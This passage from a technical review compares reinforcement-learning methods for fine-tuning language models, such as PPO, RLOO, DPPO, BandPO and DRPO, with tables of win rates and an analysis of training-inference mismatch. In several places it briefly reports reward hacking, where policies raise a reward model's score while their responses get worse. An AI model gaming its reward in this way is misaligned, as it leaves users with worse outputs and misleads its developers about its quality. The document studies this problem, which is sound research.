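Ahmadian and colleagues used two public datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with human-written summaries, plus 93,000 human comparisons between summaries. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains 112,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with the response a person preferred marked in each pair. The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on the dialogue data only. For each combination of model and dataset, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ throughout, and the reference penalty β was 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue.

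They first tested PPO's parts one at a time, using Llama on the dialogue data. They lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell each time. Next they switched off clipping for both the policy and the critic, and then removed the probability ratio too. Neither change hurt the reward, and removing clipping seemed to help slightly. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected the loss less than 5 percent of the time on average.

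With λ at 1 and no clipping or ratio, PPO becomes the plain policy gradient, which still uses a critic as its baseline and gives each token its own advantage. The main comparison included this method, PPO, REINFORCE with the running average, RLOO, and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning. RAFT samples several responses and does supervised training on the best one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the human comparisons without a reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs on 1,000 test prompts against the reference summaries for TL;DR and the preferred responses for dialogue. The win rates, in percent, are from each method's checkpoint with the highest test reward.

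| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average length in tokens, dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
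| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

PPO came last or next to last in every column. Dropping its λ, clipping and ratio together gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points across the three columns. Replacing the critic with a running average and treating the response as one action gained only another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, but it removed the need to train a second network.

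The last step, from REINFORCE to RLOO with four samples, added 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points. This step reduces variance, so noise evidently still mattered after pretraining. The gains fit the narrower claim that reducing variance is not worth adding bias. RLOO may also have benefited from more data. Ahmadian and colleagues say that, at the same number of training steps, two samples per prompt use half the sampling budget of four, so RLOO with four samples probably generated four times as many responses as the methods with one.

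Adding random noise to the reward model's scores made its ranking of responses less reliable and reduced the reward that both RLOO and RAFT achieved. RAFT lost far more because it keeps only the top-ranked response. A stronger reference penalty also hurt RAFT more.

### Whether pretraining explains the results

The clipping test is weak evidence that pretraining makes clipping unnecessary. It used only two gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in PPO's robot experiments. Clipping has no effect on the first step, and by the second the policy has changed by only one small update. A randomly initialized policy trained this way might also rarely reach the clipping range. The result shows that clipping is unnecessary when training makes only a few small updates per batch. Pretraining may make such a schedule practical because the model has less to learn.

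With one gradient step per batch, PPO's update is the same as the policy gradient update. The gradient of the ratio π_new / π_old is ∇π_new / π_old, which equals ∇log π when the two policies are the same, as they are before the first step. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes REINFORCE as a special case of PPO with one pass and one minibatch. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to configure PPO rather than whether to use it.

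The timing of the reward explains the λ result more specifically. With λ = 0.95, the final reward enters the advantage of a token 59 steps earlier with a weight of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent. The critic's predictions have to supply the rest, so the result could reflect a poor critic as much as low variance. The walking robots received a reward at every timestep, so their advantage estimates depended less on the critic. This explanation supports the recommendation of λ = 1 in preference fine-tuning, whether or not the policy started out strong.

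Response length is the main reason to doubt the PPO baseline. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter of RLOO's length. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model answered in one sentence that doing so can cause soreness or injury. RLOO with four samples opened with nearly the same sentence, then gave the cause and some advice. GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful response, and the win rates rise in the same order as the lengths from PPO up to RLOO with four samples.

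A policy that stops after one sentence when its reward model scores fuller answers higher hasn't been trained well. The training details suggest limited tuning. The team tried two learning rates for PPO and the plain policy gradient, and three for RLOO and RAFT. They list the batch sizes and penalties for the main runs but not the λ that PPO used. They also ran the λ and clipping tests on this same task, where PPO performed worst. The 20-point gap between PPO and the plain policy gradient therefore can't show how far behind a well-tuned PPO would be.

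The PPO baseline looks stronger on summaries. With 1,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 2.8-point difference between PPO and the plain policy gradient could be chance. The ten-point gap between PPO and RLOO with four samples is too large to be explained that way.

The team acknowledges that it relied on simulated win rates without checking them against human judgments, and that it did not study over-optimization, in which a policy raises the reward model's score while its responses get worse. The responses in its experiments were also short, so the argument from mild gradients needs separate evidence for responses of ten thousand tokens.

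### Replications and better-tuned PPO

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's early summarization work on the same TL;DR data. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with four random seeds each and documented more than 20 details that affect the result. Their PPO kept the parts that Ahmadian and colleagues wanted to remove, with λ at 0.95, a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2, and four passes over each batch. They also initialized the critic from the reward model, which they say improved the gradients early in training. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for PPO in *Back to Basics*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the judge was GPT-3.5 in the first case and GPT-4 in the second.

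Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source training software, made a closer comparison in *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024). It trained RLOO using the supervised and reward models from Huang and colleagues. With two samples per prompt and GPT-4 as judge, the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 78.7 percent of the time, above both RLOO results in the original paper (74.2 with two samples and 77.9 with four). Ahmadian supplied part of the code, so the replication was not fully independent, but RLOO's performance clearly held up.

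Hugging Face describes RLOO as competitive with PPO on win rate but does not claim the advantage reported in *Back to Basics*. It does report that RLOO uses 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory and trains two to three times as fast. This is a weaker claim than the one in *Back to Basics*, though it may matter more to a developer with a fixed budget.

The same experiment gives some independent support for the claim that updates are small. Clipping removed the gradient for about 3 percent of the data in Hugging Face's PPO runs and 20 to 40 percent in its RLOO runs, which clipped the probability ratio of the whole response. More gradient steps per batch barely changed the RLOO figure, so Hugging Face attributes it to rounding, which made the probabilities computed during generation and training differ slightly. If so, even the low clipping rate in *Back to Basics* may overstate how far the policy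 had moved.

PPO results vary widely from one team to another. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), PPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia won 57.3 percent of comparisons on summaries and 45.5 percent on Anthropic's dialogue data, again with GPT-4 as judge. The dialogue result was slightly below the starting model's 46.2 percent, but 16 points above the 29.2 percent that Ahmadian and colleagues reported for a Pythia more than twice the size. That difference more likely comes from the training setup than from PPO itself. PPO was a baseline in both papers, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

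The broadest comparison points back toward *Back to Basics*. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, giving every algorithm the same search budget. They call the hyperparameter search in *Back to Basics* somewhat limited. Measured against the supervised starting model, with a 2-billion-parameter model scoring the outputs, the win rates in percent were:

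| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66 | 64 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 60 | 62 |
| PPO | 54 | 57 |

PPO also ranked below all three under a 7-billion-parameter scorer. With 200 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70 percent. The 12-point gap on summaries is fairly convincing, but the 7-point gap on dialogue is less so. For PPO, they searched over the learning rate, the reference penalty and the sampling temperature, but not λ, the clipping interval or the number of passes, which are the settings in dispute. They suspect that limiting each update while also penalizing the policy for leaving the reference model holds it back too much, but they did not isolate that effect in their runs.

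Removing the critic does not stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Two of the PPO runs by Huang and colleagues on a 1-billion-parameter model reached high rewards and drifted far from the starting model, yet GPT preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Its win rate on summaries was 87.3 percent in a single run with Pythia-6.9B, up from 46.4 percent before reinforcement learning, but only 21.0 percent with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

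That paper also shows how much a win rate depends on the judge. Its own method, applied to the 1-billion-parameter model, had win rates of 60.0, 78.5 and 43.7 percent when three different judges evaluated the same checkpoints. Small gaps in win rate between papers that used different judges therefore mean very little.

### Critic-free methods since 2024

Developers have largely accepted the part of the argument about critics. Spangher and colleagues describe PPO as an early standard that has fallen out of favor. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, presents RLOO as a modern form of REINFORCE that reduces variance without the memory a critic would take. It has also become standard to teach that a whole response earns a single reward. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) presents it this way for both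 preference fine-tuning and verifiable rewards.

After the shift to verifiable rewards, researchers used critic-free methods well beyond the setting of the original experiments. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), for example, uses RLOO to train models that write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and gives the whole sequence a single advantage. GRPO does the same for long mathematical solutions. These methods work with sparser rewards and longer responses than those in *Back to Basics*, which is good evidence that a group of sampled responses can replace a critic in practice. However, few of these projects trained a critic for comparison, so they do not establish that one would do worse.

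Later work has been more divided on the other half of the argument, that the probability ratio and clipping can also be removed. GRPO dropped PPO's critic but kept its clipped ratio. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes REINFORCE++, a later method that adds PPO's ratio to REINFORCE so that it can make several updates on the same responses. According to the 2025 textbook, RLOO's advantages can be combined with PPO's clipping. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists another variant, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which computes the ratio for the whole response instead of for each token.

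Reusing responses is attractive because generating them takes a lot of compute, especially when each one runs to thousands of tokens. But a developer who reuses them by making several updates on each batch goes beyond the two small steps for which Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping unnecessary.

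## The view that limits on policy change are still needed

A developer who drops the critic still has to decide whether to limit how much each update changes the policy. Qi and colleagues train without a critic, but they argue that language models need a trust region even at very low learning rates. They object to PPO's use of the probability ratio of one sampled token, which they argue is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed when it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

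### Off-policy data before the first update

Ahmadian and colleagues reasoned that small updates keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch. That assumes the two start out identical, and in most large training systems they don't. An inference engine built for speed generates the responses, and a separate program, the trainer, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but run different code for the same calculation, and limited-precision arithmetic gives slightly different sums when numbers are added in a different order. Researchers call the resulting differences in token probabilities *training-inference mismatch*.

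*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) illustrates the mismatch with a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving a competition problem. The inference engine, picking its most likely token each time, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The trainer gave most of these words nearly the same probabilities, but where the engine chose "that", the trainer put about 56 percent on a colon and a line break. In a training run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but for some tokens it reached about 1. A difference that large gives a probability ratio of 2.7 or 0.37, far outside PPO's clipping interval, before training has changed any weights.

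Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, have an extra source of error because the generation and training programs may choose different subnetworks. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy called rollout routing replay (R3), which records the choices made during generation and repeats them in training. Another remedy is to use a 16-bit number format with finer rounding in both programs.

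Mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine also affects the probability ratio. Every ratio should be exactly 1 at the first gradient step, but this holds only if the trainer recomputes the old probabilities with its own code. If it uses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded, the ratios start out scattered around 1. Recomputing removes this scatter, but it also hides the difference between the policy being trained and the one that generated the text.

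### The penalty for length

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so an update changes it by the product of the per-token ratios. PPO's objective for a language model instead adds up the changes one token at a time, as if the rest of the response kept its old probabilities. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every token by 1.001. A 60-token response becomes 1.062 times as likely, and the sum gives a close estimate of 1.060. An 8,000-token response becomes about 2,970 times as likely, but the sum gives an estimate of 9.

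Qi and colleagues bound the damage this approximation can do. Write L for the improvement that the token-by-token estimate predicts,

L = E[ R(y) Σ (ratio of token t − 1) ], averaged over responses from the old policy and summed over their tokens.

Let T be the maximum length, ξ the largest absolute reward, and D the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. Then

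J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − 2ξ T(T−1) D².

The factor T(T−1) comes from pairing each token with all the tokens after it. At token t, the average of |ratio − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2D. Policy changes at the T − t tokens that follow can shift the distribution of the rest of the text by at most (T−t)D, and this shift contributes another factor of 2 to the error. The product is 4(T−t)D², which sums to 2T(T−1)D² over all t. The original bound for control tasks has a similar penalty, but it depends on the discount γ and becomes infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for text.

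For a response of 60 tokens, about the average for RLOO in the Llama dialogue experiment, T(T−1) is 3,540. For 8,000 tokens it is 63,992,000, about 18,000 times as large. With rewards between 0 and 1, D must stay below about 0.0038 at 60 tokens and 0.000028 at 8,000 to keep the penalty below 0.1.

No practical method comes close to that, yet training often works. The bound covers the worst case, in which every state shifts by the maximum amount and all the errors lower the reward. If D were 0.15, the penalty at 60 tokens would be 159, although a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. Qi and colleagues also derive a second bound, whose penalty is 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation distances along a response. This penalty grows in proportion to length, so the bound suits long responses better, but it is still loose. An average shift of 0.001 per token gives a penalty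 of 0.24 at 60 tokens and 32 at 8,000. Both bounds give reason to expect that the policy can safely change less per token when responses are longer, but only experiments can show whether larger changes do harm in practice.

### Why the ratio is a poor measure

The total variation distance between the old and new policies in a state is half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO applies its limit to a single sample from that average, the value of |ratio − 1| for the token that the old policy sampled.

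Suppose an update changes the probabilities of two tokens in some state from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.20. The total variation distance between the old and new policies in that state is 0.19. On average, 99 samples out of 100 give the first token, whose probability ratio of 0.808 lies inside the clipping interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The remaining sample gives the second token, whose ratio is 20. The ratio from a single sample can therefore make the same policy change look small or very large, depending on which token was sampled.

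In the paper's example, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO stops raising it, though the probability has increased by less than 0.01. Another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO can let it keep falling, though this change is already 19 times as large. Qi and colleagues say the ratio may be good enough in small action spaces, but a vocabulary with a long tail of improbable tokens makes both errors common.

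Improbable tokens come up often enough to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less were 7.8 percent of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. At that rate, a response of 8,000 tokens would contain over 600 of them. The probability ratio is also least reliable for these tokens, because small numerical errors change it most.

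Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and listed the 50 tokens that PPO's rule clipped most often at step 50. These include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which the researchers take as evidence that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the 50 also include "the", "a" and the comma, and common tokens will top any list of counts. Comparing these counts with how often the model uses each token would have been more convincing.

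### A limit on moved probability

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a direct measure of change. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), multiplies each token's term by a mask:

objective = mask × ratio × A.

The mask is 0 when the update would push the token further from its old probability and the distance D between the old and new distributions in that state exceeds a threshold δ. Otherwise, the mask is 1. An update pushes the token further away when A is positive and the ratio is above 1, or when A is negative and the ratio is below 1. Replacing D with |ratio − 1| would give PPO's clipping rule. Like PPO, DPPO never blocks an update that brings a token back toward its old probability.

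Computing D exactly would require the old and new probabilities of every vocabulary entry at every position. For one response of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 256 million numbers per policy. DPPO instead treats each step as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance is then just

D = |new probability of the sampled token − old probability of the sampled token|.

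This estimate of the distance can be too low but never too high, because it misses any shifts in probability among the other tokens. Another version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. In a preference fine-tuning run, those 20 held 99.4 percent of the probability at the start and 99.9 percent after 100 steps. Training worked about equally well with both versions, so the simpler one seems good enough.

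DPPO can use KL divergence instead of total variation, with the same two outcomes. The table shows how far the sampled token's probability can move before each rule stops pushing it further.

| Old probability | PPO, ratio 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, total variation 0.15 | DPPO, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.15 | nearly 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.00002 to 0.08 |
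| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.92 to nearly 1 |

Both versions of DPPO let the probability of a rare token rise far more than PPO does, tens of times more at an old probability of 0.01 and thousands of times more at 0.0001. For near-certain tokens, the KL version is much stricter than PPO, and the total variation version is only slightly stricter. At a threshold of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger runs, the total variation version is no stricter than PPO, because a token whose probability falls by more than 0.2 has a ratio below 0.8, and PPO would already have stopped pushing it down. At that threshold, the total variation version allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, as PPO does.

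### Runs without a trust region

The researchers tested whether a trust region matters at the low learning rates usual for language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach a perfect score. Each batch had 64 problems with 8 responses each, and the trainer took four gradient steps per batch. The researchers deliberately used a low-precision number format so that numerical problems would show.

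| Method | Limit on policy change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with probability ratios | none | collapsed |
| CISPO | none, but the ratio's weight has a cap of 3 | collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL | ratio clipping against probabilities the trainer recomputed | collapsed |
| DPPO | moved probability, against the inference engine's record | stable, nearly perfect reward |
| DPPO with KL, recomputed probabilities | moved probability, against the trainer's own figures | collapsed |

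In the failed runs, training-inference mismatch grew until performance collapsed. The last row changes only the reference point of a method that had been stable, which is good evidence that a trust region should be centered on the policy that generated the text. The researchers estimate that skipping the recomputation also cuts the cost of training by roughly a quarter.

CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025, keeps gradients that PPO would set to zero. It weights each token's gradient by the ratio, up to a cap. The cap is 3 in this experiment, so a token whose ratio has reached 100 still gets a gradient with weight 3. This preserves learning on rare tokens. But if a token in a bad response has already fallen in probability from 0.9 to 0.3, CISPO still pushes it down with weight 0.33, and no rule limits how far it can fall.

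Updates of that second kind were the dangerous ones. Qi and colleagues started with the unlimited policy gradient, which collapses, and looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block an update only when the response scored below average and the sampled token had already lost at least 0.5 of probability. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse, nor did a threshold of 0.5 measured against recomputed probabilities. At most 0.5 percent of updates passed the 0.5 threshold, and the reward became more erratic as their share rose. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token the model considers likely can damage what it learned in pretraining, but they did not test this explanation.

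This is strong evidence for having a limit, but weaker evidence for any particular limit. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping against the inference engine's probabilities would also have blocked every one of these updates.

### Giving rare tokens more room

Replacing the ratio also affects learning speed. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO, it learned substantially faster with clipping switched off for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. Most of the tokens clipped in the unmodified run had probabilities under 0.15, and many came from high-entropy states.

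DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, introduced an earlier fix called clip-higher. It raises the upper end of the clipping interval from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower end at 0.8, so that the probabilities of promising rare tokens can rise further. An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that relaxing the lower end is more useful. For tokens with probabilities under 0.1, removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance then dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. Training apparently benefits when the probabilities of unlikely tokens can fall quickly after a failed response.

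Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, arrived at nearly the same rule by starting from clipping. They point out that a token with probability 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 under an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability. Allowing it to rise by 0.4 would take a limit of about 6, which would not constrain a token at 0.8. BandPO computes a separate clipping interval for each token, based on how high or low the token's probability could go while the whole distribution stays within a given divergence of the old one.

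This calculation needs only the sampled token's probability rather than one variable per vocabulary entry, because raising one token's probability produces the least divergence when all the others shrink in the same proportion. For KL divergence, the result is the two-outcome formula that DPPO uses. Given the same old probabilities and threshold, BandPO and the KL version of DPPO stop the same updates, and both papers settled on a threshold of 0.05. The last column of the table of intervals above also applies to BandPO.

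The BandPO team ran its own comparison on four models, with three runs per setting. The scores are average percent accuracy over 32 attempts per problem on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with clip-higher | BandPO, KL 0.05 | BandPO, looser for likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
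| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama, 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

BandPO beat plain GRPO by 2.4 to 4.4 points and clip-higher by 0.8 to 3.1. On the 3-billion-parameter model, however, BandPO with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10 scored 20.4 and 20.3, slightly below clip-higher, so part of its lead there depends on the choice of threshold. The variant in the last column keeps BandPO's wide intervals for rare tokens but gives likely tokens the looser upper limit of clip-higher. It scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than BandPO across the four models. These differences are small, but they are direct evidence for the other half of Qi and colleagues' criticism, that a fixed ratio is too loose for common tokens.

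The team also counted the tokens each rule clipped while training the 3-billion-parameter model. BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall as GRPO, and clip-higher clipped roughly half as many. In the GRPO run, about 20 percent of all clipping stopped improbable tokens from becoming more probable, and that share was 60 percent during the first 50 steps. Under BandPO it was close to zero. Two rules can therefore have the same clipping rate while restricting quite different parts of the policy.

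### Larger models and preference fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues then trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations. Four used the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters: the base model with R3, the base model without R3, the base model with only a small set of added weights trained, and the version already trained to reason. The fifth used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter base model. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens in three configurations and 8,000 in the other two. Within each configuration, all methods used the same learning rate and batch size, and all measured policy change relative to the inference engine's probabilities.

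DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and finished higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in all five comparisons. CISPO collapsed on the 30-billion-parameter base model without R3, and GRPO with clip-higher collapsed on the reasoning version. DPPO without R3 beat the other methods with R3. DPPO also stayed ahead of GRPO at every threshold setting tested, so an under-tuned baseline is a less likely explanation for its lead here than in *Back to Basics*.

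The total variation version used a threshold of 0.2 in four of these configurations. At that threshold it blocks almost no updates that the baseline's ratio clipping would have allowed, so its lead there must come almost entirely from blocking fewer updates. The experiments are stronger evidence that PPO restrains rare tokens too much than that it restrains common ones too little.

Two further runs used a learned reward model instead of a check for correct answers. Qi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on a set of preference prompts and Qwen3-4B on Anthropic's dialogue data, comparing DPPO with GRPO. In both, DPPO's reward rose faster and ended higher.

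A higher score from a reward model is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the policy may be exploiting the model's errors. The researchers checked a Qwen3-4B model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline system. (The appendix lists the Gemma prompts as this model's training data, so it may come from a separate run.) After 150 steps, DPPO's average reward was 51.3 and GRPO's was 36.7. With a correction for length, DPPO won 80.9 percent of comparisons, GRPO 77.1 percent and the untrained starting model 59.4 percent. DPPO's reward reached 70.3 by step 450, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which the team takes as a sign of reward hacking. Looser limits let a policy raise its reward faster, but when the reward is flawed, they also let the policy start exploiting the flaws sooner.

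### If clipping is rarely active

Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss and that removing it did no harm, while Qi and colleagues found that training without a limit collapses. Both results can be right, because the updates that caused the collapse made up at most 0.5 percent of the total. A limit that rarely takes effect can therefore still prevent failure. Averages can also hide the problem. In the study of zero mismatch, a GRPO run that used recomputed probabilities had nearly flat estimates of KL divergence for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

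The settings also differ in ways that should make limits matter more in the later experiments. Dialogue responses in *Back to Basics* averaged around 60 tokens, while responses in the collapse experiment could reach 8,000. If 0.5 percent of tokens received harmful updates, an 8,000-token response would contain about 40 such tokens, and a 60-token response would usually contain none. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch, and Qi and colleagues took four. The earlier work also used a learned reward and a reference penalty of 0.10, which pulls the policy toward its starting point in every batch. The collapse experiment used a verifiable reward and no such penalty.

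Neither team varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The preference runs with DPPO don't settle the question either, because they compare two kinds of limit and include no run without one. The later work doesn't overturn the finding that a developer can leave out clipping when using short responses, a learned reward and a couple of small steps.

### Penalties in place of masks

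Yao and colleagues, a team that includes Qi and several others from the DPPO paper, object to the mask itself. Under DPPO a token's gradient keeps its full strength up to the threshold and then drops to zero, and nothing pulls the token back once it has gone too far. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that changes gradually:

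weight = 1 − |new probability − old probability| / δ, when the update moves the token further away,

and 1 plus the same fraction when it moves the token back. Beyond the threshold the weight becomes negative, so the update reverses.

The DRPO experiments covered six settings, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the settings used 8-bit arithmetic, which makes mismatch worse. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six, while methods that use ratios often collapsed in the 8-bit runs. DPPO needed more tuning than its first paper suggests. Its best threshold was 0.15 in one setting and 0.6 in another.

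The published settings don't fit the explanation, however. Yao and colleagues set δ to 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1. With that threshold, the weight always lies between 0.92 and 1.08, so it never becomes negative and no token is pulled back. If the code follows the formula exactly, DRPO is almost the same as having no trust region, but the code may scale the penalty differently. Until someone clears that up, we can't learn much from the results about why the method works.

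The same experiments contain some of the best evidence against strict limits. In several settings the plain reweighted objective, with no trust region, did well, and adding ratio clipping or a hard mask could make it worse. But it was unreliable, and its accuracy dropped in three of the six settings, from 25 to 17 percent in the worst case. Yao and colleagues conclude that a trust region is still necessary but that its form is crucial.

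*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) raises a narrower objection to DPPO. DPPO's mask tests closeness with the divergence, but it still tests direction by checking whether the sampled token's ratio is above or below 1. If one token's ratio is a poor measure of how far a distribution has moved, it may also be a poor guide to whether the next update will move it further.

### Removing the mismatch instead

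If training-inference mismatch causes the collapses, removing it might make the limits unnecessary. The zero-mismatch study tested this with VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. Its first experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping, which is close to what Ahmadian and colleagues recommend. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the run with an ordinary engine began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 29 to 7 percent. The VeXact run kept improving without a trust region, reaching a reward of 0.75 and an accuracy of 53 percent.

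In the same study, clipping did not make up for mismatch. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with PPO's clipped ratio. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93. With an ordinary engine and recomputed probabilities, it fell to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the engine's own probabilities, as Qi and colleagues advise, avoided the drop to nearly zero, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

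The team attributes that last result to the trainer improving its own version of the policy, which doesn't always improve the version that generates text. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3 percent of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage, while none did with VeXact. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) addresses the same concern with a method that proposes updates using the inference engine's probabilities and accepts them only if an estimate suggests that the inference-side policy has improved.

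Matching the two programs exactly reduces speed and can't fix every source of mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate numerical error, which stays roughly constant, from what they call policy lag. Policy lag arises in systems that let the inference engine keep generating with old weights while the trainer moves on, and it grows with every update. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps with two faulty inference engines, one that used coarse 8-bit numbers and one that never received the new weights. The table gives the percentage of held-out puzzles solved. The starting model solved 8.2 percent, and a run without either fault reached 46.5 percent.

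| Training rule | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no probability ratio | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO without clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Reweighting by the ratio, with a cap of 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| The same, after removing the average gradient in each state | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Clipping kept PPO working despite numerical error but did no better than the plain policy gradient, and it failed completely when the engine ran old weights. The PPO runs measured change from the trainer's policy just before each batch. If the engine still runs the original weights, that reference policy moves with the trainer, so the clip doesn't account for how far the trainer and engine have drifted apart. Li, Zhou and Lan cite other work in which PPO trained successfully with old weights, and they attribute the difference to the reference policy. Their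 method clips the ratio against the weights the engine is using and updates those weights when the ratios become too spread out. This agrees with Qi and colleagues about where to anchor a trust region, though the evidence comes from very short runs on a tiny model.

The two papers report different results from capping the ratio. In the table above, reweighting with a cap of 2 nearly matched the fault-free run on the 8-bit engine. Qi and colleagues found that a cap of 3 made training collapse sooner, and they suspect that the cap suppresses the signal from rare tokens. The runs in the table lasted only forty steps, which may be too few to show the collapse that Qi and colleagues saw.

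*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is a failure of optimization that arises from noisy gradients, not a fixed numerical fault. It reports that a sudden increase in average response length is an early sign of the mismatch. Lowering the learning rate at that point stabilized training, reduced the mismatch and gave higher peak performance than reweighting by the ratio. A lower learning rate makes every update smaller, so it also limits how far the policy moves, though it doesn't check individual tokens.

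## Whether preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning in the full sense

Critics, clipping and λ all come from reinforcement learning, so whether a language model needs them depends partly on whether training on human preferences is a reinforcement learning problem. Some researchers call it a contextual bandit, which is a simpler problem. Others call it statistical inference, say it barely counts as reinforcement learning, or defend calling it reinforcement learning. Different parts of PPO would be unnecessary depending on which description is right.

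### A checklist from the textbook definition

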